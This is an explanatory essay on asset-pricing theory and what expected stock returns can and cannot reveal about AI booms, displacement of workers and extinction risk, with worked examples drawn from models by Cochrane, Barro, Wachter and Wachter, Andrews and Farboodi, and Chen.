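# Expected stock returns and the risks of AI: what asset prices do and do not show

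## What does an expected stock return measure?

The expected return on a share is the probability-weighted average gain from holding it over some period, using today's estimate of the probabilities. Economists and commentators disagree about how much expected returns and share prices can reveal about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 American shares reached their highest valuation since late 1999 on one common measure, according to *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger 2026), while some researchers feared that AI would put large numbers of people out of work, or kill everyone. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, published on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who worry about AI but will not bet on a fall in the market do not really expect it to turn out so badly. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of prices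 and returns, which textbook finance supplies.

### Payoffs, prices and returns

A shareholder collects dividends and can sell the share, so the payoff of a share over a year is the dividend plus the price at the end of the year. The return is the payoff divided by the purchase price, minus one. Someone who pays 100, collects a dividend of 3 and sells at 105 has earned 8%.

That 8% is a realised return, which the holder learns only afterwards. An expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a share costs 100 and in a year will be worth 120 with a probability of 90%, and nothing with a probability of 10%. Its expected return is also 8%, although no holder will earn 8%, because they will either gain 20% or lose everything. A share can therefore have a positive expected return and still carry a real chance of ruin. The expected return also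 depends on whose probabilities are used. Someone who put the chance of ruin at 30% would calculate an expected return of −16% for the same share at the same price.

Investors compare risky returns with the risk-free rate, the return on an asset whose payoff is certain. No asset fits that description exactly, so economists usually use the yield on government bonds. A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. The equity premium is the expected return on the stock market minus the risk-free rate. In the textbook chapter *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the financial economist John Cochrane reports that over fifty years in the postwar United States, real stock returns averaged 9% a year and the real return on Treasury bills averaged about 1%. These realised returns are an imperfect guide to the expected premium, and Cochrane counts good luck among the possible explanations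 of the gap.

### The pricing equation

Cochrane derives the price of an asset from a choice that every investor faces. To buy one more share is to consume a little less today and, with luck, a little more later. Investors go on buying as long as the later consumption is worth more to them than what they give up now, and they stop when the two are equal. At that point

P = E[M × X]

P is the price today. X is the payoff, which may be a different amount in each possible future. E stands for the expectation, the average over those futures weighted by their probabilities. M is the stochastic discount factor: the weight investors give to a dollar in each possible future, higher where they expect to be poor and a dollar matters more. ("Stochastic" means only that nobody knows in advance which value of M will apply.)

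Marginal utility is the satisfaction from one more dollar's worth of consumption. In Cochrane's basic model, M is future marginal utility divided by marginal utility today, multiplied by a factor slightly below one to allow for impatience. The more risk-averse people are, the more steeply M rises as they get poorer. With the utility function economists use most often and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, an investor whose consumption halves values the next dollar four times as much.

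The equation needs few assumptions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) begins its study of bond yields from the same formula, which holds as long as there is no arbitrage, meaning no way to get something for nothing by trading. Cochrane points out that the equation still holds if investors also have wages or other income from outside their portfolios.

In a simple example, next year brings either a boom or a slump, with equal probability. Investors are well off in the boom, where M is 0.80, and badly off in the slump, where M is 1.12. The share below pays 120 in the boom and 80 in the slump, so its price is half of 0.80 × 120 plus half of 1.12 × 80, or 92.8.

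| Asset | Payoff in boom | Payoff in slump | Expected payoff | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 4.2% |
| Share | 120 | 80 | 100 | 92.8 | 7.8% |
| Insurance | 0 | 100 | 50 | 56.0 | −10.7% |

The share is cheaper than the bond, though both have the same expected payoff, because it pays most when its owners least need the money. Its buyers earn a premium of 3.6 percentage points in return. Insurance costs more than it pays on average, but people sensibly buy it because it pays when they most need the money. Cochrane's example is fire insurance, which pays when your house burns down.

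A put option pays its holder if an asset falls below a set price before a set date. A put on the whole stock market is insurance of this sort. If investors in general judge the odds correctly, someone who buys such puts year after year should expect to lose money on them. Much the same is true of a short position, which gains when an asset's price falls. A short position in the market loses, on average, the premium that shareholders earn.

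The general rule takes two lines of algebra. Divide the equation by the price, and write R for the payoff per dollar invested (1.08 for a gain of 8%), so that 1 = E[M × R]. A certain return can come outside the average, which makes the risk-free return R<sub>f</sub> equal to 1/E[M]. For a risky asset, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Hence

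E[R] − R<sub>f</sub> = −R<sub>f</sub> × cov(M, R)

An asset that does well when investors are rich has a positive premium, because M is low at those times and the asset's return therefore has a negative covariance with M. The premium is negative if the asset does well when investors are poor. Cochrane writes elsewhere that risk premia should reflect the tendency of assets to do badly in bad economic times.

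Volatility alone therefore does not raise an asset's expected return. If an asset's returns are uncorrelated with M, its expected return equals the risk-free rate. Economists call such risk idiosyncratic. The risk that one AI company loses customers to another is largely of this kind, since a shareholder can own both. By contrast, investors should demand a higher expected return for holding assets that would collapse along with incomes across the economy.

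The size of the reward is much harder to estimate. In Cochrane's postwar figures, shares returned on average about 8% a year more than bills, with a standard deviation of 16%, while consumption varied by only about 1% from year to year. The basic model can fit those figures only with a risk-aversion coefficient of 50, or 250 after allowing for the weak correlation between consumption and the stock market. This is the equity premium puzzle. Either people fear risk far more than economists had thought, or shareholders were lucky, or something is badly wrong with the model. So the equation is sound as a framework, but any particular estimate of M used in it is open to doubt.

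### Growth and the price of a share

Most shares pay dividends for many years, and the price is then the sum of all the discounted payments. The sum has a simple form if next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at a constant rate g ever after, and investors require a constant return r. The series D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … adds up to

P = D/(r − g)

provided that r is greater than g. (If growth matched or outran the required return for ever, the sum would be infinite, which is a warning against putting forecasts of explosive growth straight into the formula.) Rearranged, it gives the expected return:

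r = D/P + g

Shareholders can expect a return equal to next year's dividend as a percentage of the price, plus the growth rate of dividends. The price-dividend ratio, an asset's price divided by its yearly dividend, is a common measure of how expensive the asset is.

A share with a dividend of 2, expected growth of 4% and a required return of 7% costs 66.7. Its price will rise to 100 if investors come to expect growth of 5%, or if they still expect 4% but accept a return of 6%. The expected return is 7% in the first case and 6% in the second, and nobody can tell which case applies from the price and the dividend alone. Andrews and Farboodi note that in their own equation, too, a change in share prices may come from the discount factor or from the expected payments, so they study government bonds, whose payments are fixed.

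Cochrane (2013) reports in *Eugene Fama* that high prices relative to dividends have reliably preceded seven years of low returns, and have not preceded higher dividends or profits. On that record, an expensive market is mostly a market with a low expected return. Someone who thinks AI will raise profits as nothing has before will not find this past record decisive. The formula is also cruder than the pricing equation. Cochrane warns in his textbook chapter that a single risk-adjusted rate is difficult to use correctly over many periods, especially when expected returns change over time.

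### Bad news and the return that follows it

Suppose a share will make a single payment in one year. Investors expect the payment to be 100 and require a return of 8%, so the price is 100/1.08, or 92.6. Investors then learn that AI will seriously damage the company's business, and they cut their expectation to 60. The price immediately drops to 60/1.08, or 55.6. Existing shareholders lose 40%, but anyone who buys the share afterwards pays 55.6 for an expected payment of 60, so the expected return is still 8%.

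Bad news lowers a stock's price immediately, but it need not lower the return investors expect afterwards. Whoever owned the stock when the news came takes the loss. A stock can therefore have a normal expected return even when investors expect a great deal of damage, as long as the price already reflects it.

Bad news can raise the expected return. If the damage would come at a time when investors are poor for other reasons, they may now want an expected return of 10% to hold the share, and the price goes to 54.5 instead. Cochrane describes something similar in December 2008, when prices fell and expected returns rose. Typical investors could see a buying opportunity, but the economy was collapsing and they felt unable to take the risk.

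Suppose an investor believes the bad news before others do, while the price is still 92.6. She expects a payment of 60, and so a loss of 35%, which gives her good reason to sell. A pessimist's expected return differs from the return that investors in general expect exactly when the pessimist thinks the price is wrong.

In real markets, the cause of a price movement is rarely clear from the movement itself. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value and then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes some of the recent volatility in asset prices to uncertainty about how much AI investment will translate into earnings, which would be a change in X.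 But a change in M could have produced a similar fall if investors had become more nervous while expecting the same earnings.

### Efficient markets

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably earn more than a normal risk-adjusted return, meaning an expected return that only compensates for the asset's risk. The economist Eugene Fama gave the classic definition in 1970, calling a market efficient if its prices "always 'fully reflect'" available information. Prices come to reflect information because traders compete to profit from it. When traders see a sign that an asset will be worth more, they buy it, which pushes the price up until the opportunity is gone.

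There is considerable evidence for this. Cochrane's 2013 talk on Fama's work cites studies in which trading rules and market newsletters forecast share prices essentially no better than luck, and professional managers did no better than chance. An efficient market can still crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash from what was known. So even if markets are efficient, investors may not have foreseen what AI will do, because they can use only the information available.

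The hypothesis is hard to test because one has to know what the right price would be. In an interview also titled *Eugene Fama*, Walker put the definition to Fama, who accepted it but denied that prices must therefore roughly follow a random walk. Fama then explained what he calls the joint hypothesis problem, which is that any test of efficiency also tests some model of how the market prices risk. Low returns follow high prices, for example, and Fama interprets this as investors accepting a smaller reward for risk in good times. Others think that investors get carried away, or that indebted funds amplify the swings when losses force them to sell. Cochrane remarks that these views agree on the facts so far, and that only more precise models can tell them apart.

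### Three questions that the debate merges

People arguing about AI and the stock market often confuse three questions: whether the price is high, whether the expected return is positive, and whether the future will be good for people.

Whether share prices look high depends on the earnings they are compared with, and they were expensive relative to past earnings but fairly ordinary relative to forecast earnings. Leger's measure, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, divides share prices by a long average of past earnings, and it reached 40.3 in 2026. The forward price-earnings ratio instead uses the earnings that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) relays an analyst's figures for early November, when this ratio was below its average of 19.1 over the previous decade.

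An expected return can be positive even when prices are high. Leger's own model, despite the high ratio, gives a return of 1.3% a year over the next 16 years. That is before inflation, so with inflation at 2% investors would lose purchasing power. A "positive" return can therefore mean one above zero in dollars, above inflation or above the risk-free rate, and people do not always specify which.

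Share prices are evidence about whether the future will be good only insofar as they reflect how much money shareholders will receive and how much they will need it. For example, AI could raise an economy's total income from 70 to 75 while wages fall from 60 to 40 and profits rise from 10 to 35. Shares could then more than triple in value while people who live on wages lose a third of their income. If those people own no shares, their hardship does not enter M either. Andrews and Farboodi likewise distinguish a belief in AI's transformative potential from a belief in profit opportunities that may never lead to widespread prosperity. Conversely, if competition among AI companies drove their profits to zero, customers would gain enormously and shareholders would not.

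Extinction is the extreme case. Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, has a median expectation that AI will boost the economy enormously, but he also sees a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. Investors presumably place no value on payments due after humanity has died out, so M is zero in that future, as Andrews and Farboodi observe, and anything a share might nominally pay then adds nothing to its price today. Other things being equal, a greater chance of extinction by a given date would lower the value of every payment due on that date by the same proportion, whether from a share or a safe bond, so comparing their prices would not reveal the greater risk.

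## Would the prospect of AI booms and disasters make expected returns negative?

In standard asset-pricing models, the prospect of AI booms and disasters raises the equity premium, and the expected return on the stock market usually stays positive. These models treat the market as a share in the whole economy, so it does well when its owners are rich and badly when they are poor. Economists developed the disaster part of the theory long before modern AI, while trying to explain why shares had returned so much more than government bills.

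### A small chance of a crash

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that shareholders earn a high premium because they run a small risk of economic catastrophe. Many of his colleagues thought this explanation worked only if disasters were more frequent and severe than the record showed. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 episodes in 35 countries over a hundred years in which real GDP per person fell by 15% or more, most of them due to the world wars, the Great Depression and later slumps in Latin America and Asia. That makes the chance of a country entering a disaster about 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%, and the worst, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%.

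Shares did very badly in the peacetime disasters. During the Great Depression, they lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation in the countries with data, while government bills gained 7.5%. In the world wars, bills did badly as well as shares, because inflation destroyed much of the value of government debt. Barro treats such inflation as a partial default and assumes it accompanies 40% of disasters.

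His model takes a share to be a claim on everyone's consumption. With its terms rearranged, his formula for the equity premium is

γσ² + p(1 − q) × E[L × ((1 − L)<sup>−γ</sup> − 1)]

Here γ is risk aversion, σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth in ordinary years, and p is the annual chance of a disaster. L is the fraction of consumption lost in a disaster, and q is the chance that bills then lose as much as shares.

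The first term, the reward for ordinary ups and downs, is only 0.16 percentage points when γ is 4 and σ is 2%. The second term multiplies the loss by the extra weight that investors give to a dollar after the loss. If consumption halves, investors value a dollar 16 times as much as before, so the expression inside the average is 0.5 × 15, or 7.5. It is only 0.14 for a fall of 15%, the smallest that counts as a disaster, and 37 for a fall of 64%, the largest on record. The largest disaster therefore adds about 270 times as much to the premium as the smallest. Most of the premium comes from a few extreme disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

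Barro's results for a risk aversion of 4 are as follows.

| Annual chance of a disaster | Expected return on shares | Expected return on bills | Equity premium | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 9.7 |
| 1.7% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 19.6 |
| 2.5% | 4.4% | −0.7% | 5.2% | 37.0 |

These figures are for companies without debt. If companies owe half as much as their equity is worth, the premium in the middle row rises to 5.4%, not far from the 7% that shareholders in the seven largest rich economies earned between 1954 and 2004. But this result depends heavily on risk aversion. If risk aversion is 3 instead of 4, the premium with debt is only 2.4%.

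More danger raises the premium in this model but lowers the expected return on shares. Frightened people want to save more, so they bid up the prices of assets that might preserve their wealth. Bills gain most, so the return on bills falls further than the return on shares. Shares also become more expensive relative to earnings. A price-earnings ratio of 37 could therefore be a sign of fear, and we can't infer from high prices alone that investors are relaxed about AI. But the ratio rises with danger only under two conditions. Barro's utility function uses a single number for both people's dislike of risk and their reluctance to shift consumption between years, and that number must be above one. The disaster must also be global. If investors can trade across borders and the danger is confined to one country, Barro finds that shares in that country's output get cheaper.

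The expected return on shares is the dividend yield plus expected dividend growth, so it can be negative only if investors expect dividends to shrink each year by a larger percentage than the yield. Barro's disasters, which have a 1.7% chance of striking each year and an average size of 29%, lower expected growth of 2.5% by about half a percentage point. Disasters of that average size would have to strike roughly every twelve years to reduce expected growth to zero, and even then shareholders could expect to earn the dividend yield.

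### Returns in years without a disaster

Shareholders who live through a calm period earn the reward for bearing disaster risk without suffering a disaster, so their average return overstates what they could have expected. The share with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, for example, returns 20% in good years, but its expected return is 8%.

That example exaggerates the bias in real data. In Barro's model, leaving out the disasters raises the average return on shares by the chance of a disaster times its average size, which is again about half a percentage point. With debt, it raises the measured premium by about 0.4 points. Most of the premium is real compensation for a danger that investors had in mind. A historian who looked only at the calm years would see high returns and very steady consumption, and would struggle to say what risk shareholders had been paid for. Investors could therefore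 have feared a catastrophe throughout decades of good returns.

In Barro's simplest model, the risk of disaster never changes, so share prices move only as much as consumption does. In calm times that implies a standard deviation of 2% a year, far below the figure of about 23% in the data. Wachter (2013), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, lets the probability of disaster vary. This accounts for much of the market's volatility and makes the return on shares over bills partly predictable. If that is right, news about the dangers of AI could move the market a good deal even if no disaster happens.

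### Adding AI booms

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, extend the theory to sudden good news. From the surge in spending on data centres, they infer that one AI boom multiplies the productivity of the AI sector by about 2.7. They then ask how the chance of further booms would affect interest rates and the equity premium. For small probabilities their premium is approximately

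γσ² + p<sub>d</sub>(e<sup>d</sup> − 1)(1 − e<sup>−γd</sup>) + p<sub>b</sub>(e<sup>b</sup> − 1)(1 − e<sup>−γb</sup>)

The letters d and b stand for the log sizes of a disaster and a boom, and p<sub>d</sub> and p<sub>b</sub> stand for their annual probabilities. A log size of 0.66, for example, means that consumption is multiplied by e<sup>0.66</sup>, or 1.93.

With risk aversion of 3, the terms come out like this:

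- Ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2%, so the first term is 3 × 0.02², or 0.12 percentage points.
- Disasters have a probability of 3.6% a year and a log size of −0.15, a fall of 14%. The second term is 0.036 × 0.139 × 0.568, or 0.28 points.
- Booms have a probability of 4% a year. If AI makes up the whole economy, their log size is 0.66, and the third term is 0.04 × 0.935 × 0.862, or 3.2 points.

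The log size of 0.66 is two thirds of the log of 2.7. Output at first rises by 93% rather than 170% because, when productivity jumps, companies have not yet built the extra computers and factories that would make full use of it. If AI is only part of the economy, Wachter and Wachter scale the boom down by AI's share of output. They consider three scenarios for the end of the decade. In the "moderate" scenario there are no more booms and AI is 8% of output, in the "transformative" one there is one more boom and AI reaches 19%, and in the "singularity" there are two more and it reaches 39%. In each case they hold AI's share fixed from then on and calculate returns. The last row below is the limit in which AI has taken over the economy. The figures use their exact formula, which gives slightly lower premiums than the approximation, and the final column is the sum of the two before it.

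| Case (risk aversion 3) | Rise in consumption in a boom | Risk-free rate | Equity premium | Expected return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 3.63% | 0.39% | 4.02% |
| Moderate | 5% | 3.81% | 0.42% | 4.23% |
| Transformative | 13% | 4.00% | 0.55% | 4.55% |
| Singularity | 29% | 4.18% | 1.00% | 5.18% |
| AI dominates the economy | 93% | 4.16% | 3.53% | 7.69% |

Every expected return is positive and higher than in the economy without AI. Wachter and Wachter's abstract reports that the premium rises by about 3 percentage points, but that figure comes from the last row of the table. In the moderate scenario the premium barely changes. Their slides for the same study, dated May 2026, instead give a range for the increase, from 0.6 points in the singularity case to 3.15 points in the economy dominated by AI. They also argue that all these figures understate the long-run effect,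 since consumption would keep rising after the initial jump as companies built more capital.

### Why good news counts as risk

Investors want compensation for the chance of a boom because its payoffs arrive when they are already rich and value extra money less. After consumption has risen by 93%, an investor with risk aversion of 3 gives a dollar only 14% of the weight it has in an ordinary year. The chance of a boom therefore raises the average payoff on shares by more than it raises what investors will pay for them, which makes the expected return higher.

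A 4% chance each year of a 93% rise adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected growth, which Wachter and Wachter's formulas split between the risk-free rate and the premium. The 14% that investors still value goes into the risk-free rate, raising it by about half a point, because people who expect to be richer want to save less. The remaining 86% goes into the premium. The total is the same at other levels of risk aversion, but the risk-free rate would get slightly more than half of it with a risk aversion of 1 and almost none with 6.

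Investors discount payoffs in a boom by at most 100%, so a boom can add no more to the premium than its probability times its size. A disaster's contribution has no such limit. Barro likewise finds that bonanzas, his term for booms, add much less than disasters of equal size. With his risk aversion of 4, a 50% loss adds about 19 times as much to the premium as a 50% gain. Booms matter in Wachter and Wachter's last row only because they are enormous and come every 25 years on average.

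Their disasters, by contrast, are mild and have nothing to do with AI. If their economy without AI also faced a 0.9% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that halved consumption, the same approximation implies that the premium would rise by 3.2 points, as much as from the boom, while the risk-free rate would fall from 3.6% to roughly zero. The expected return on shares would fall only from 4.0% to about 3.6%, so someone who looked at that return alone would hardly notice that investors had begun to fear a catastrophe.

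Past returns also understate expected returns when a possible boom has not occurred, the opposite of the error caused by a lack of disasters. If the chance of a boom is 4% a year, there is a 44% probability that none occurs in twenty years. Without a boom, shareholders in the economy dominated by AI would have earned about 4.0% a year on average over that period, slightly less than the 4.16% on safe bonds, even though their expected return was 7.7%.

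### How much weight the figures can bear

Wachter and Wachter do not solve their full model, in which the AI sector grows gradually and investment competes with consumption. They use two simpler versions to show the range of possible effects, and they call the assumption of a frozen AI sector unrealistic. Without AI, their premium is 0.39%, a small fraction of what shareholders have historically earned, so the changes between rows deserve more attention than the levels. They acknowledge that most disciplined models of this kind fail in some respect.

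The 4% chance of a boom is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on an assumed equity premium. The calculation adds a premium of 5% to the 2.7% real yield on 30-year inflation-linked government bonds, and rounds the sum to a required return of 8%. It then subtracts the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which was 1.06% in May 2026. This leaves dividend growth of about 7% a year, all of which is attributed to AI booms. Since a boom raises productivity in the AI sector by 169%, it must have a probability of about 4% a year. With a premium of 2%, the same steps would give a probability of about 2%, and a boom term of 1.7 points instead of 3.2. The calculation is therefore a way of exploring what booms would do to returns, but it provides no independent evidence of what investors now expect to earn.

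Wachter and Wachter also assume that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years, is exactly one. In their model, equity therefore always costs 49.5 times a year's consumption, whatever the prospects. The "dividend yield" stays at 2%, so each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the expected return. In reality, share prices might rise as soon as investors foresaw the booms. Existing shareholders would then get part of the gain at once, and later buyers would earn less. The S&P 500's price of about 94 times dividends suggests that this could have happened, although dividends are not the same as consumption. People who buy at that price could still expect a positive return unless dividends were going to shrink by more than about 1% a year.

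### Extinction

None of this applies to an AI that kills everyone. The disaster term in Barro's formula vanishes if q is 1, meaning that bills always lose as much as shares. This helped him answer an objection from Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who had first described the equity premium puzzle. They pointed out that interest rates had not moved as the theory seemed to require when the danger of nuclear war rose and fell. Barro replied that a nuclear war would probably also bring default on government bills, "especially if it led to the end of the world!" A greater chance of disaster would lower the bill rate, but a greater chance of default would raise it, so the theory made no clear prediction.

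Andrews and Farboodi treat the end of the world more exactly, using the fact that M is zero in a future with nobody left to value a payment. Let s be the probability that M is above zero at some later date. The price of an asset that pays X on that date is then

P = E[M × X] = s × E[M × X | M > 0] + (1 − s) × 0

where the vertical bar means "given that". A second asset that pays X′ on the same date has a price P′ with the same s in front. Divide one price by the other and s cancels:

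P/P′ = E[M × X | M > 0] / E[M × X′ | M > 0]

The relative price of the two assets depends only on what investors believe about the futures in which M is above zero. If such a price ratio changes, something other than the probability of extinction must have changed. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a test when comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds.

For example, suppose a safe bond costs 96.0 and a share costs 92.8, and each has an expected payoff of 100 in a year. Investors then learn that there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the payment date, and nothing else changes. The bond falls to 86.4 and the share to 83.5, so the share still costs 96.7% as much as the bond. If payments to the dead count as zero, each asset's expected payoff is now 90, and the expected return is still 4.2% on the bond and 7.8% on the share. Survivors earn 15.7% on the bond and an average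 of 19.7% on the share.

The cancellation works only for payments on the same date, and stocks are claims on payments spread over many decades. A constant annual risk of extinction lowers the value of distant payments most, because humanity has to survive longer for anyone to receive them. A share with a dividend of 2, growth of 4% and a required return of 7% costs 66.7. If people learn of a 1% annual risk of extinction and everything else stays the same, the price falls to about 49, while a one-year bill loses only 1%. Buyers at the new price still have an expected return of 7% a year, including the chance of total loss, and 8.1% if humanity survives. So fear of extinction, like other bad news, would hurt existing shareholders without giving later buyers a negative expected return.

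Andrews and Farboodi point out that unlimited abundance would have the same effect on prices as extinction in this model. If AI gave everyone as much as they could want, an extra dollar would be worthless, and M would again be zero.

Pricing models also treat extinction very differently from disasters that leave survivors. They give a dollar more weight as people get poorer. If someone with risk aversion of 3 is left with a tenth of their former consumption, a dollar gets a thousand times its ordinary weight. At extinction, the weight drops to zero. An AI catastrophe that ruined the survivors but left financial contracts intact could therefore have a huge effect on the premium even at very low odds, while one that killed everybody would have none, at least between payments due on the same day. This makes pricing models least informative about extinction, the outcome that worries some people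 most.

### When the premium would be negative

The equity premium equals −R<sub>f</sub> × cov(M, R). It is therefore negative only if shares act as insurance, tending to pay best when the investors who price them are worst off.

In the models of Barro and of Wachter and Wachter, changing the odds of booms and disasters changes the size of the equity premium but cannot make it negative. Both treat equity as a claim on aggregate consumption, so its return rises with consumption while the stochastic discount factor, M, falls. Because this assumption guarantees a positive premium, finding one in these models is not evidence that AI will make shareholders better off.

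Real shares are claims on profits, and AI might raise profits while lowering the incomes of many people who own shares. Models of displacement start from this possibility. But for shares to serve as insurance, they must pay well when an investor's total income falls, even after counting the gains on those shares. A loss of wages is not enough. Someone with a salary of 80 and an income of 20 from shares is worse off if AI halves the salary and doubles the share income, because their total falls from 100 to 80. If the salary were 20 and the share income 80, the same changes would raise the total to 170, and shares that paid best at such a time would not serve as insurance.

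A small example shows the difference between a negative premium and a negative return. In it, AI is equally likely to spread quickly or to stall. M is 0.80 when investors are well off and 1.12 when they are badly off, so the risk-free rate is 4.2%.

| When AI spreads, investors are | Payoff if AI spreads | Payoff if AI stalls | Price | Expected return | Premium (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
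| Well off | 120 | 80 | 92.8 | 7.8% | +3.6 |
| Badly off | 120 | 80 | 99.2 | 0.8% | −3.4 |
| Badly off | 150 | 50 | 104.0 | −3.8% | −8.0 |

In the second row, shares return less on average than safe bonds but still make money. The expected return is negative only in the third row, where the insurance is so valuable that the negative premium outweighs the risk-free rate. Wachter and Wachter's 30-year real yield of 2.7% gives a rough threshold for 2026. Over 30 years, the premium would have to be below −2.7% a year for shareholders to expect to lose purchasing power. Even then, holding shares could make sense for people who needed the insurance.

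People who predict a crash in AI shares usually think that prices are too high because other investors have misjudged what companies will earn. Such a forecast requires no unusual covariance, and the investors who set the price could still expect a large positive premium. Wachter and Wachter's figures show how much prices can depend on the growth forecast. At a required return of 8% and growth of 7%, shares cost about 94 times dividends. If investors came to expect growth of 3% and still required 8%, shares would cost only 20 times dividends, a fall of almost 80%.

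Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be building data centres out of collective over-optimism, as telecommunications companies did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If so, share prices would fall and some companies might go bankrupt.

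## Could AI shares be expensive because AI may make their buyers poorer?

AI shares could be expensive partly because investors fear that AI will make them poorer. If AI may cut people's incomes while enriching the companies that sell it, shares in those companies are a form of insurance, and people pay more for insurance than they get back on average. Economists use the term "displacement" for this shift of income and consumption away from typical workers and investors towards the owners of new technology.

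### How innovation can hurt investors

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, describe how innovation can make most current members of an economy poorer even as the economy grows richer. New companies reduce the profits of old ones by competing with them, and new methods make older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to innovators who have not yet entered the market. Today's investors would like to buy a stake in those innovators' future profits, but the innovators don't yet have companies to sell shares in. Existing workers and shareholders therefore bear the risk, however widely they diversify.

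Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 and newcomers take 25 of it, leaving 85 for everyone else. The economy has grown by 10%, but the people who own today's shares are 15% poorer. The stochastic discount factor, M, depends on their own consumption, so it rises in a boom. This cannot happen in the models of Barro or of Wachter and Wachter, where investors own the whole economy.

Growth shares are shares in companies whose value lies mostly in future projects. These companies are better placed than others to exploit new technology, so their shares partly protect investors when innovation speeds up. Investors therefore accept a lower expected return on them. This helps explain the value premium, the tendency of shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets to earn more than growth shares.

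Displacement also helps explain why the equity premium is high, according to Gârleanu and colleagues. Most listed companies are established ones, and innovation cuts their profits at the same time as it cuts their owners' other income. Displacement can thus raise the expected return on the market as a whole while lowering it on the shares of likely winners, which serve as insurance. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) also derives a high market premium from displacement. Innovators cannot sell claims on ideas they have not yet had, so people who own shares in innovative companies miss part of the gains.

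### A model of AI displacement

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Chen uses "singularity" to mean a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI. His model has a household and a group of AI owners. The household represents the typical investor, who sets the prices of listed shares. The AI owners hold private AI capital that the household cannot buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies.

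Each year, a singularity occurs with a small probability p. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. Since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the household's consumption falls by 25%. Singularities can recur, and each one halves the household's share again.

The household can buy two kinds of listed shares: AI shares and other shares. AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at first, and a singularity raises that to 32%. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so AI dividends grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.32/0.15, or 3.2. Other shares' portion of the total falls from 85% to 68%, so their dividends grow by a factor of only 1.2.

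A singularity is therefore good for both kinds of share but bad for the household. With risk aversion of 4, the household values an extra dollar 0.75<sup>−4</sup>, or about 3.2, times as much after a singularity as before. (AI dividends grow by the same factor only by coincidence.) Multiplying dividend growth by this value gives about 10 for AI shares and 3.8 for the others.

To find prices, let v be the price-dividend ratio before a singularity, v′ the ratio after it, and G the factor by which dividends grow in it. Then

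v = 0.905 × [(1 − p)(1 + v) + p × 3.16 × G × (1 + v′)]

The number 0.905 reflects both the household's impatience and ordinary growth of 2% a year. For other shares, G is 1.2 in every singularity, so v′ equals v. If p is 1%, the equation becomes v = 0.930 × (1 + v), which gives a ratio of 13.3.

AI shares are harder to price because their dividends cannot triple at every singularity. A second singularity would raise AI dividends from 32% of the total to 46%, so they would grow by a factor of only 2.1. The exact solution works backwards from a distant future in which AI companies pay nearly all dividends. Chen's paper also contains a shorter formula, which sets v′ equal to v for AI shares. At a probability of 1%, this formula gives a ratio of 76, almost three times the exact answer of 26.5, so it is not useful for judging magnitudes.

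These are some of the exact results. The second column is the chance that a singularity, if it comes, kills everyone.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
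| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If there were no chance of a singularity, both ratios would be 9.5. A singularity that happens once a century on average is enough to make AI shares nearly three times as expensive.

### What the insurance costs

Chen reports prices but not expected returns, which can be calculated from the same equations. The next table holds the chance of a singularity at 1% and the chance of extinction at zero, and varies only what happens to the household. AI dividends more than triple in every row.

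| Household's consumption in a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | Risk-free rate | Expected return on AI shares | Premium on AI shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% (Chen's case) | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 |
| Does not change | 11.8 | 9.7 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Rises by 50% | 9.1 | 8.8 | 13.7% | 15.6% | +1.9 |

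In the middle row, AI shares cost more than others only because their dividends may grow faster. The price gap is wider in the top row because the household also wants insurance. In the bottom row, the household gets its full share of the boom, and it wants to be paid for the risk of holding AI shares.

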